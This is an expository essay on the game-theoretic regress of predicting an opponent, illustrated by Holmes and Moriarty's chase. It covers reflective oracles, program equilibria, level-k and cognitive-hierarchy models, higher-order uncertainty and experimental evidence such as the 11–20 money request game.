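The program keeps printing guesses that approach the right answer, but it never indicates that it has finished. The halting problem is limit-computable in this sense. We can run a program and guess "runs forever" until it halts, then change the guess to "halts". We change the guess at most once, but while it is still "runs forever", we can't tell whether it is final.

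Leike and colleagues find a reflective oracle by searching through partial ones. At stage $k$, the search has tentative answers to the first $k$ queries, each rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for at most $k$ steps and checks whether any answer already breaks the oracle's conditions. If none does, the search adds another query and makes the answers more precise. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, and the answers of a true reflective oracle always pass. The search therefore returns to each stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

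When the train reached Canterbury, Holmes would have a preliminary answer but could not know how good it was. He also could not use a finished reflective oracle to solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide too much information.

### Beliefs that contain their own best responses

By Nachbar's theorem, two players who each give positive probability to every total program can't both have computable best responses to their beliefs. Leike and colleagues replaced the total programs with a larger class, which contains everything a program can do with access to a single reflective oracle. Such a program can calculate a Bayesian player's average over this class and use one more query to find the better of two actions, so the player's best response also belongs to the class. They prove this for every prior whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

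Until then, theorists had found only small classes of strategies that contain a best response to beliefs about their own members. One such class, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until a set day, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A best response to beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. This is no longer true if we add Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

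In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they prove one. In their theorem, the players know the game, which is computable and repeated forever. Each player best responds to beliefs that give positive weight to every strategy in the class. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, play from some round onward resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

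Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates his requirement that it contain a deterministic version of each random strategy in it. For example, the class contains a random strategy that, on day $t$, queries the oracle about program $t$ and does the opposite of the answer. It contains no deterministic version of this strategy, because any deterministic strategy in the class is some program on the list, and on that program's day it takes an action that the random strategy never takes.

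Foster and Young's theorem is harder to set aside. In it, small random amounts in the payoffs make exact indifference almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' payoffs must be computable, which excludes almost all the values that Foster and Young allow. They add that the oracle determines how programs that never halt count in the players' beliefs, and that this is enough to make two actions exactly equally good. Both replies are correct, but the oracle now produces the exact indifference that Foster and Young considered a freak coincidence.

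Players who don't know the game can get stuck playing badly even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players face Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first player wins when the pennies match, and repeats heads, heads, tails. The second wins when they differ, and always shows heads. He wins only a third of the time, though repeating tails, tails, heads would win every time. He never tries it because he is almost certain that showing tails even once would earn him nothing from then on.

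Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from his current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. They prove that there are limit-computable strategies of this kind for which, in any computable game and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

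These results all require the players to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might fit people who share a culture.

### Players who predict their own choices

So far, each player has predicted the others but treated his own choice as outside the world he predicts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that real agents can't be separated from the world in this way, because they are part of their environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that predict their own actions together with everything else, as many current AI systems do.

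Meulemans and colleagues let their agents use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about whether a single forecast, $\rho$, gives the next symbol in a sequence a probability greater than $p$. The forecast is an average over programs that can themselves query $\rho$, so its definition contains the regress, but they prove that a consistent $\rho$ exists. Programs that never halt drop out of the average, so the inductor doesn't have to assign their missing probability arbitrarily. However, agents using the inductor must all start with the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action. They can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan without limit.

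An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent expects the other to match its choice with probability $c$, whatever it chooses. It then expects $3c$ from cooperating and $c + 5(1-c) = 5 - 4c$ from defecting, so cooperation looks better if $c$ is above 5/7. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can be sure of a match, which makes $c = 1$.

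This differs from the best responses discussed so far, which take the other player's choice as given. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. They prove that agents approach a version of this equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any history, their planning horizons grow without limit, and their approximation errors shrink to zero. Cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning doesn't help Holmes, because if his choosing a station is evidence that Moriarty has chosen the same one, both stations look equally bad.

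### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can also cooperate by comparing source code. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text, as in the chase with a referee. One such program is "if the other text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The programs only compare two texts letter by letter, so neither has to simulate the other.

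He proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way, as long as each player gets at least as much as he could guarantee himself. The players can't gain from this in the zero-sum chase, because any amount above 40 for Moriarty leaves Holmes with less than he can guarantee. Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one of them contains an extra space.

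In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues avoided this problem with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, and otherwise defect. If two such programs meet, it might seem that each could wait forever for a proof about the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. As Demski and Garrabrant state it, if we can prove that a proof of a statement $P$ would make $P$ true, then we can prove $P$. Let $P$ be "both programs cooperate":

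1. If $P$ has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program then cooperates, so $P$ is true.
3. We have now proved that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof.
4. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs can have different text, and neither can be exploited as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough.

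Löb's theorem can also make a program choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let $P$ now be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would take the $5, and the second half of $P$ would be true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. Bárász's programs avoid this problem because they look for proofs about the opponent, not about the results of their own choices.

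Searching for proofs doesn't help Holmes either. Suppose he goes to Dover unless he can prove that Moriarty will go there, in which case he gets out at Canterbury. Moriarty goes to Canterbury unless he can prove that Holmes will go to Dover. If Holmes found his proof, Moriarty would go to Dover, which he does only if he has proved that Holmes will go there. But Holmes would get out at Canterbury, so Moriarty would have proved something false, which is impossible if their proof system is sound. Holmes's search must therefore fail, and he goes to Dover. If Moriarty can search long enough to confirm that Holmes's search fails, he can prove that Holmes will go to Dover, and he catches him there.

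### Simulation that stops at random

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. Each simulating program then copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

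Let $D$ be the expected number of programs in the chain, including the one that starts it. There is always one program, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ it starts another chain of the same kind, so

$$D = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chain has ten programs on average and exceeds 50 in only about one game in 200. It can be any length, but it ends with probability 1, so no referee has to detect an infinite loop. However, if each level of simulation doubled the running time, the average would be infinite for any $\varepsilon$ of one half or less. The programs therefore need to be able to call each other without slowing down at every level.

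To check whether this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player uses Oesterheld's program and the other uses any program that halts and cooperates with probability $c$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$. With the payoffs above, the other player expects

$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3 - 5\varepsilon)\,c - (1-\varepsilon)\,c^2.$$

Always cooperating gives him 3 and always defecting gives him $1 + 4\varepsilon$, so always defecting is no better as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. But he could also mix, and the expression is greatest at $c = 1$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at most one third. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, he would get slightly more than 3 by cooperating five times in six. Two copies of the program are therefore in equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ is at most one third, which means the chain contains at least three programs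 on average.

The choice to cooperate outright matters here. If both programs instead defected outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copied each other, every chain would end in defection and each player would get 1. Either player could then get 2.7 by switching to a program that always cooperates, because the opponent would copy it nine times in ten.

In the chase, ending the simulation at random produces something close to a mixed strategy. Suppose that each man's program goes to Dover outright with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and otherwise simulates the other's program and best responds to the station it gets. Holmes then goes to Dover with probability $p = 0.1 + 0.9(1-q)$ and Moriarty with probability $q = 0.1 + 0.9p$, which gives about 0.50 for Holmes and 0.55 for Moriarty. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both approach one half, the equilibrium of the capture-or-escape game. On the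 1944 payoffs, the programs would still approach one half instead of 0.4 and 0.6, because each best responds to a single simulated station, and that response is the same however much the escape through Dover is worth. The reflective oracle gets the right proportions because it compares average payoffs.

### Morgenstern's arbitrary act

None of these constructions gives Holmes and Moriarty perfect foresight as Morgenstern defined it. With that foresight, they could predict the oracle's next draw and the point where a simulation stops, as well as the result of a coin toss. His argument that such foresight is self-defeating in the chase still holds.

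The constructions do refute a more general reading of his argument, that people who foresee how the chain ends will always respond and so restart it. If Moriarty knows that the oracle sends Holmes to Dover four times in ten, he gains nothing by changing his own probability of going there. Two players who use Oesterheld's program in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be certain of each other's final choice, and neither wants to change programs. Their interests differ, unlike those of Schelling's couple, because each would like to defect while the other cooperates.

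How much remains arbitrary depends on the construction and the game. Tennenholtz's players must settle on the same text before they play, and the game doesn't determine which of the many suitable texts they use. In the department store, the floor depends on which oracle the couple have, a choice they don't make and can't explain. The 1944 chase has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives Holmes the same odds, and only the draw is left to chance. Bárász's programs don't need an arbitrary act, because Löb's theorem rules out the case where both find no proof and defect, so the chain ends in a proof.

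## Cut-offs: when the stopping point changes the answer

Even without a reflective oracle or a copy of Moriarty's code, Holmes can end the regress on the train by thinking a few steps ahead and then acting, much as a program with a time limit does. He would then be using a cut-off, a rule that ends the chain of mutual prediction after finitely many steps. A cut-off barely changes what a player does in some games, but it determines who wins the chase.

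### The chase repeats every four levels

In level-k reasoning, each player best responds to an opponent one level below him, down to a level-0 player who follows some simple rule. Suppose both level-0 men in the capture-or-escape game ride to Dover. The payoffs then determine each man's choice at every higher level.

| Level | Holmes goes to | Moriarty goes to | If both stop at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
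| 0 | Dover | Dover | capture |
| 1 | Canterbury | Dover | escape |
| 2 | Canterbury | Canterbury | capture |
| 3 | Dover | Canterbury | escape |
| 4 | Dover | Dover | capture |

The choices at level 4 are the same as at level 0, so they repeat every four levels. If both men stop at the same level, Moriarty wins at even levels and Holmes at odd ones. A man who thinks exactly one level further than the other always wins, because he is best responding to the other's actual choice, but a man who thinks three levels further always loses. For example, a level-3 Holmes rides to Dover because he expects a level-2 Moriarty to get out at Canterbury. A level-0 Moriarty doesn't consider getting out early, so he also rides to Dover and catches Holmes.

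We can't tell from Doyle's ending how many levels of reasoning either man used. The ending fits a Holmes at level 1 or 2 and a Moriarty at level 0 or 1, and it fits equally well if either man reasons four levels higher.

The rule at level 0 matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose level-0 players toss a fair coin instead of riding to Dover. With the 1944 payoffs, Holmes then loses an average of 25 points at Dover and 50 at Canterbury against a level-0 opponent, while Moriarty gains 50 at Dover and 25 at Canterbury. Both level-1 men therefore ride to Dover, as the level-0 men did before. Every choice in the table now comes one level later, so if both men stop at the same level, the man who would have lost under the old rule wins.

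### Beliefs about several levels at once

A level-k player is certain that his opponent stopped exactly one level earlier. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace this with a belief about all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the share of people who stop at level $h$, a level-k player believes that the share at each lower level is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \qquad \text{for } h < k,$$

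and that nobody thinks as far as he does. He is overconfident, but he has the relative sizes of the lower groups right. For the shares themselves, the model uses the Poisson distribution,

$$f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Each level is $\tau/h$ times as common as the one below, so high levels are rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the growing amount of calculation that each further step requires. With $\tau = 1.5$, the shares at levels 0 to 4 are about 22, 33, 25, 13 and 5 per cent.

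These beliefs stop the cycle in the capture-or-escape game if level-0 players again ride to Dover. A level-3 Holmes thinks that 69 per cent of Moriartys are at level 0 or 1 and go to Dover, so he gets out at Canterbury instead of switching back to Dover. This figure falls at higher levels, but never below 55 per cent. Every Holmes from level 1 upwards therefore gets out at Canterbury, and every Moriarty from level 2 upwards looks for him there. Beliefs settle down because each new group is smaller than the last. Camerer and colleagues point out that a player at a high level gains nothing by thinking one step further.

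The answer depends instead on $\tau$. If people think three steps on average, a level-3 Holmes expects only 47 per cent of Moriartys to be at Dover, so he goes there. Every higher-level Holmes also goes to Dover, as does every Moriarty from level 5 upwards. The model doesn't determine $\tau$, which has to come from the measurements in the next section.

Single levels also give unstable answers in games other than the chase. Suppose 100 firms must decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for 30. If level-0 firms toss a coin, about half of them enter. A level-1 firm expects too many entrants and stays out, a level-2 firm expects an empty market and enters, and a level-3 firm stays out again. Camerer and colleagues consider such flips between odd and even levels a weakness of the level-k model. In their own model with $\tau = 1.5$, half of the level-0 firms and all of the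 level-2 firms enter, which is about 36 of the 100 firms.

### Two sellers who converge

Economists call the earlier market with two sellers a Cournot duopoly, after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. If we rescale it so that the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$ and a level-0 seller brings nothing, the quantities at the next levels are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16. As before, each step halves the distance to the equilibrium quantity, which is now 1/3. The seller's losses shrink even faster. Against a rival who brings 1/3, a seller who brings $q$ earns

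$$q\left(\tfrac23 - q\right) = \tfrac19 - \left(q - \tfrac13\right)^2,$$

so each step cuts his loss to a quarter. At level 4 he earns only 0.4 per cent less than the best he could do.

Stopping early can still eliminate the sellers' profit. If both stop at level 1, each brings 1/2 and the price falls to zero. If both stop at level 2, each brings 1/4 and earns 1/8, which is more than the 1/9 they earn in equilibrium. If both stop at level 4, each earns 15/128, which is within 6 per cent of the equilibrium profit.

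The error shrinks because a change in one seller's quantity moves the other's best response by only half as much. In general, best responses contract if they change by at most $b$ times the change in the other player's choice, for some $b$ below 1. After $k$ steps from a starting point $x_0$, the distance to the equilibrium $x^*$ then satisfies

$$|x_k - x^*| \le b^k\,|x_0 - x^*|.$$

A late cut-off does little harm when best responses contract toward the equilibrium, but the cut-off determines the outcome when they cycle or move away from it. Retraining a forecasting model settles under a condition similar to contraction.

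Cut-offs can change the answer even when a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose a third seller joins the market. If each expects the other two to bring $x$ apiece, his best response is $(1-2x)/2$, so the levels start at 0 and alternate between 0 and 1/2 forever, although the equilibrium quantity is 1/4. With four sellers, the equilibrium quantity is 0.2, and each step multiplies the error by 1.5. If they start at 0.201, they reach about 0.005 after 13 steps. The sellers could find the equilibrium by solving one equation, but they won't reach it by reasoning step by step.

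### Beliefs far up the chain

A cut-off can also apply to what players know about the game. Suppose that the two sellers face a price of $\theta - q_1 - q_2$ and neither is sure of the demand $\theta$. Each must then estimate $\theta$, the other's estimate of $\theta$, the other's estimate of his own estimate, and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz (2002), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, show that seller $i$'s equilibrium quantity is

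$$q_i = \frac{E_i[\theta]}{2} - \frac{E_iE_j[\theta]}{4} + \frac{E_iE_jE_i[\theta]}{8} - \cdots,$$

where $E_i[\theta]$ is his own estimate and $E_iE_j[\theta]$ his estimate of the other seller's. If both quantities must lie between 0 and 1, anyone who knows the first $k$ estimates can predict his quantity to within $1/2^k$. A mistake of 0.1 about his fifth-level estimate changes the prediction by only about 0.003.

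Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar bound, with an error proportional to $b^k$, for all games whose best responses contract when players are uncertain. They warn that the number of levels needed may still be too high to be useful. For instance, cutting an error of 0.5 to 0.001 takes 9 levels if $b$ is 0.5 but 59 if it is 0.9.

They also give a game in which each player wants his action to equal $\theta$ plus $b$ times the other's action. The weight on the $k$th-level estimate is $b^{k-1}$, which grows with $k$ if $b$ is above 1. With $b = 2$, an error of 0.01 in the tenth-level estimate changes the action by more than 5.

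Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players can behave quite differently when they know a fact through many levels than when it is common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, work through a numerical version. Two players each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets $\theta$. A player who attacks alone gets $\theta - 1$, and one who stays at home gets 0. If it is common knowledge that $\theta$ is 2/5, both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is both staying at home. A player who knows that $\theta$ is 2/5 should attack only if he thinks the other will attack with probability at least 3/5.

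Now let $\theta$ be either 2/5 or −2/5, with equal probability. Only the first player sees which it is. If it is 2/5, his computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which sends a confirmation, which the first computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message goes astray with probability one half, and the exchange then ends. The players see how many messages their own computers have sent or received, and reason as follows:

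1. If $\theta$ is −2/5, the first player stays at home, because attacking loses him points whatever the other does.
2. A second player who has received nothing thinks that $\theta$ is −2/5 with probability 2/3. He would lose at least 0.8 points on average by attacking, so he stays at home.
3. A first player whose message brought no confirmation knows that either his message or the reply went astray. The first possibility is twice as likely, so he thinks with probability 2/3 that he faces the player in step 2. He stays at home too.
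4. The same argument applies to a player who has received one message, then to one who has received two, and so on without end.

So nobody ever attacks. After 20 messages, a player knows that $\theta$ is 2/5, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through 20 levels. He still stays at home because of what he would do in a case that both players have ruled out.

If we replace −2/5 with 6/5, the same chain leads to the opposite result. At 6/5, attacking is better whatever the other player does, so the first player attacks. In each later step, a player thinks the other will attack with probability at least 2/3, which is above 3/5, so everyone attacks. A player who has seen 20 messages has the same first 20 levels of beliefs about $\theta$ in both versions, so nobody could predict what he will do from those levels alone.

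Ending the exchange early can help the players. Suppose one message in ten gets lost. With endless confirmations, a player who gets no answer still thinks his own message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so nobody attacks. But if the computers send a single message and no confirmations, the first player can be 90 per cent sure that it arrived. There is then an equilibrium in which he attacks whenever $\theta$ is 2/5 and the second player attacks whenever he gets the message.

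Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the e-mail game is typical. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, whose actions are best responses to beliefs of their own, and so on at every level. Both stations are rationalizable in the chase, as the earlier table of four types showed. They show that for any rationalizable action and any number $k$, we can find a player whose first $k$ levels of belief are almost the same as the original player's, but for whom only that action is rationalizable.

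Their proof starts from players who have an action that is best whatever the others do. One example could be a seasick Holmes who would get out at Canterbury even if Moriarty were waiting there. A Moriarty who is sure that he faces this Holmes stops at Canterbury. A healthy Holmes who is sure that he faces this Moriarty rides to Dover, and a Moriarty who is sure that he faces this healthy Holmes follows him there. The next Holmes in the chain gets out at Canterbury. This is level-k reasoning again, except that the player at the start of the chain has a reason for what he does. Adding two layers changes Holmes's station, so someone who knew 30 levels of his beliefs still could not say where he would get out.

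The theorem doesn't apply to every game. If a player has only one rationalizable action, as in the duopoly, small changes in his beliefs make no difference. The proof also requires that each action be the best one, whatever the others do, under some possible payoffs. If it is common knowledge that Holmes never gets seasick and has no similar reason to prefer one action whatever Moriarty does, the chain above has no starting point. *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) objects that the theorem assumes players have no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta, 2013) adds that requiring a prediction to hold without any common knowledge of payoffs is often too demanding.

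The result also depends on which changes count as small. In both versions of the e-mail game, $\theta$ is 2/5 only half the time, whereas in the game with common knowledge it is certain to be 2/5. The economists Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris allow only changes that keep these starting probabilities close to those of the original game. Weinstein and Yildiz report that under this restriction, a nearby game can still force both players to stay at home, but none can force them to attack.

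But limiting players to small doubts about payoffs doesn't always help. In a later article, Weinstein and Yildiz study a Cournot market in which the firms know each other's payoffs through a very large number of levels, and have common knowledge that the payoffs are very close to the original ones. Even then, equilibrium rules out only outputs above what a monopolist would produce. The four-seller example suggests why. If an error grows by half at every level, a tiny doubt far up the chain can become a large difference in output.

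### Can a player justify stopping?

The obvious justification for a cut-off is that further thought costs more than it gains, and in the duopoly this can work. Against a rival who brings 1/3, moving from 3/8 to 5/16 gains a seller 0.0013, and the next step gains 0.0003. If each step costs him 0.001, he should stop at 5/16. He doesn't have to know the equilibrium in advance. Successive quantities fall on opposite sides of it, so once he has worked out 3/8 and 5/16, he knows it lies between them.

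In the chase, Holmes can't tell from his latest steps of reasoning whether another step is worth taking. Every second step changes his station, and the hundredth can matter as much as the second. He would need to know how far Moriarty has thought, but the regress began because he was trying to predict Moriarty.

A player who stops must also believe that his opponent uses a simpler rule than he does. *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) illustrates this with a duopoly. If a seller thinks that his rival always brings a fixed quantity, his own quantity depends on what he thinks that quantity is. If he allows that his rival may reason this way too, his own quantity also depends on what he thinks his rival believes. At each level, his rule is more complicated than any he thinks his rival might use. Two such sellers are each wrong about how the other reasons, even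 if both happen to bring the equilibrium quantity.

Deciding whether further thinking is worth the effort also takes thought, and a player could ask whether that thought is worth the effort too. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, notes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and asks what would make it rational to do so. This second regress doesn't need an opponent. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of someone choosing between $100 and a prize that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. He can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. He could guess, try to work it out, look for a faster method, or buy a book of methods without knowing how useful it would be.

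Lipman turns this regress into a search for a fixed point. Let $D_0$ be the person's possible actions and $S_0$ everything he is unsure of about them. $D_1$ contains every procedure for investigating $S_0$ before acting. He may also be unsure how well these procedures work, so $S_1$ adds those doubts, and $D_2$ contains every procedure for investigating $S_1$. The regress ends at a stage $\alpha$ where

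$$D_\alpha = D(S_\alpha).$$

At this stage, every way of investigating his remaining doubts is already among his options.

Going through all the finite stages is generally not enough. A procedure that first investigates a doubt from $S_0$, then one that appears only in $S_1$, then one from $S_2$, and so on, belongs to no finite stage. Lipman therefore collects the finite stages into a new starting point and continues from there, as often as necessary. He proves that this always reaches a fixed point if continued long enough, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many separate doubts a single calculation can address. Without a limit, there would always be more procedures than doubts the model could describe, for the same reason that a set has more subsets than members. Although the finite levels don't determine what a person thinks of an endless procedure, they completely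 determine a probability distribution, which is why Mertens and Zamir could stop after them.

Holmes's deadline can simplify his case. If he has time for only a fixed number of calculations, and each has finitely many possible results and addresses finitely many doubts, the finite stages are enough.

At the fixed point, we can assume that the person chooses the option that looks best to him. This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to assume someone can't find the best action but can find the best way to look for it. Lipman doesn't expect anyone to go through the sequence in his head, since the theorist constructs it. The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and it takes the person's view of his options as given, even if that view is badly mistaken. Also, no procedure can remove all uncertainty about itself.

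Holmes can therefore stop at level 2 without contradicting himself if he thinks more thought isn't worth the effort. With a different view of what more thought is worth, he could stop at level 3 just as consistently. Lipman's result shows that a cut-off can be coherent, but it doesn't determine where it should be.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Morgenstern said that only an arbitrary act could end the chain. This could mean that the act doesn't follow from the players' rationality. In the chase, every cut-off is arbitrary in this sense, because the payoffs don't favour any level. Theorists face a similar problem when they choose a model. Rubinstein remarks that once they drop the assumption of full rationality, infinitely many plausible models remain, which leaves "a strong sense of arbitrariness".

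An act can also be arbitrary in the sense that the opponent can't predict it. If Holmes always stops at level 2, he may have no reason for choosing that level, but a Moriarty who knows his habit will be waiting at Canterbury. In the equilibrium mixture, the payoffs determine that Holmes should go to Dover four times in ten, but Moriarty can't foresee any particular draw. Morgenstern's arbitrary act has to be unpredictable in the chase but not in the duopoly, where a seller who knows that his rival always stops at 5/16 can earn only about 0.0001 more than he would by bringing 1/3.

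Finally, "arbitrary" can mean that no evidence explains the act. If psychologists traced Holmes's habit of stopping at level 2 to the limits of his memory, the habit would no longer be arbitrary in this sense, though it still wouldn't follow from rationality. Evidence about beliefs far up the chain is much harder to find. Weinstein and Yildiz call modellers' assumptions about these beliefs "arbitrary and unverifiable", because real people are unlikely to consider very high levels.

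Evidence about where people stop can also make them easier to predict. Suppose that Moriarty reads that people think 1.5 steps on average, and that level-0 players ride to Dover. He still doesn't know at which level this particular Holmes will stop, but in the cognitive hierarchy model 78 per cent of Holmeses get out at Canterbury. He would catch those Holmeses by waiting there, compared with half in equilibrium, but he would lose this advantage once they read the same research.

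## What people do: laboratory experiments and field data

Moriarty could exploit people's usual stopping point only if he knew where it was. Economists have been measuring it since the 1990s, mostly in games their subjects had never played.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran a contest with groups of 15 to 18 students in Bonn. Everyone picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize. If people pick at random, the average is about 50, so someone who expects this should guess 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and further steps of the same reasoning lead to 15 and then 10. These guesses approach 0, the only number that is a best response when everyone guesses it.

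None of the 67 students in this version chose 0 in the first round. Many guesses clustered around 33 and 22. The average was about 37, so the best guess was about 24, and anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and played it would have lost. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the clusters moved to around 25 and 13. In both versions, multiplying 50 by the target fraction once or twice gives the clusters, so the students probably reasoned in steps from 50 rather than choosing 33 because they liked the number.

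Each group played four rounds and learned the average after each one. The guesses fell towards 0, but Nagel measured each later guess from the previous round's average and found that the students did not take more steps as the rounds went on. A group can approach the equilibrium without anyone reasoning more deeply, because people who always take two steps from the last average would bring it from 37 to 16, then 7, then 3.

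In 1997 the *Financial Times* ran the two-thirds contest for its readers, with air tickets as the prize. The average guess was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. The readers had days to think and chose whether to enter. Their lower guesses could reflect more thought, keener entrants or the expectation of cleverer rivals.

### Requesting between 11 and 20 shekels

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to make each step of reasoning easy to take and recognise. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

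The game avoids several problems with the guessing contest. Nobody has to calculate an average, and there is no equilibrium in pure strategies to guide people to a particular number. A player who expects random requests should also choose 19, so level 1's choice doesn't depend much on what level 0 does. Beliefs needn't be exact either. A player who expects the other to request either 19 or 20 should choose 18 over either of those if he thinks the chance of 19 is above 52.5 per cent.

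In the mixed equilibrium, every request that players make with positive probability must earn 20 on average. A request of 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player requests 20, so that probability must be 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory, and two variants to other students. The table gives percentages.

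| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium, basic game | Basic game (108 students) | Cycle version (72) | Costless version (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 8 |

In the basic game, 74 per cent of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 per cent in equilibrium. Almost all of those who did later explained their choice by a chain of reasoning that started from 20. Students who requested less than 17 often said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as a fourth step.

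The variants test two possible reasons for stopping early. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also gets the bonus if the other requests 11, which makes 20 a more prominent starting point. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays a basic 17 shekels, so a player gives up no more money by taking further steps after the first. In both variants, most students took fewer steps than in the basic game, so neither an obscure starting point nor the lost shekels can explain why people rarely go beyond three steps.

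Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. That was a good guess in the basic game, where requesting 17 earned an average of 23 shekels against the students' actual choices, more than any other request. A fourth step, to 16, would have reduced this to 22.4. In the cycle version, however, nearly half the students requested 19 because they expected too many others to request 20. They earned about 21.6 shekels, when requesting 18 would have earned them 27.4.

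A limit of human thought could explain these beliefs. Arad and Rubinstein cite psychologists who found that most people can't follow a sentence of the form "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks that A is doing something". But a player can reach 16 without holding such a sentence in mind, just by subtracting one from the last number at each step.

Other experimenters have replicated the basic result, but in five games with a very similar structure their data contradicted the level-k model. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found little learning when people repeated the game. Under time pressure, choices came closer to equilibrium, though Lindner and Sutter say this may be a coincidence. They suggest that people in a hurry are less drawn to the high numbers, which would mean that these players got closer to equilibrium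 by thinking less.

### Inferring a level from a choice

To infer a player's reasoning from a guess, experimenters have to assume where the reasoning began. In the two-thirds contest, a guess of 30 is closest to level 1 if level-0 players average 50. But a player could also reach 30 in three steps, by noticing that the target can't be above 67, that it can't be above 44 since nobody sensible will guess more than 67, and that by the same reasoning it can't be above 30. A player might also choose 30 without any such reasoning, just because they like the number.

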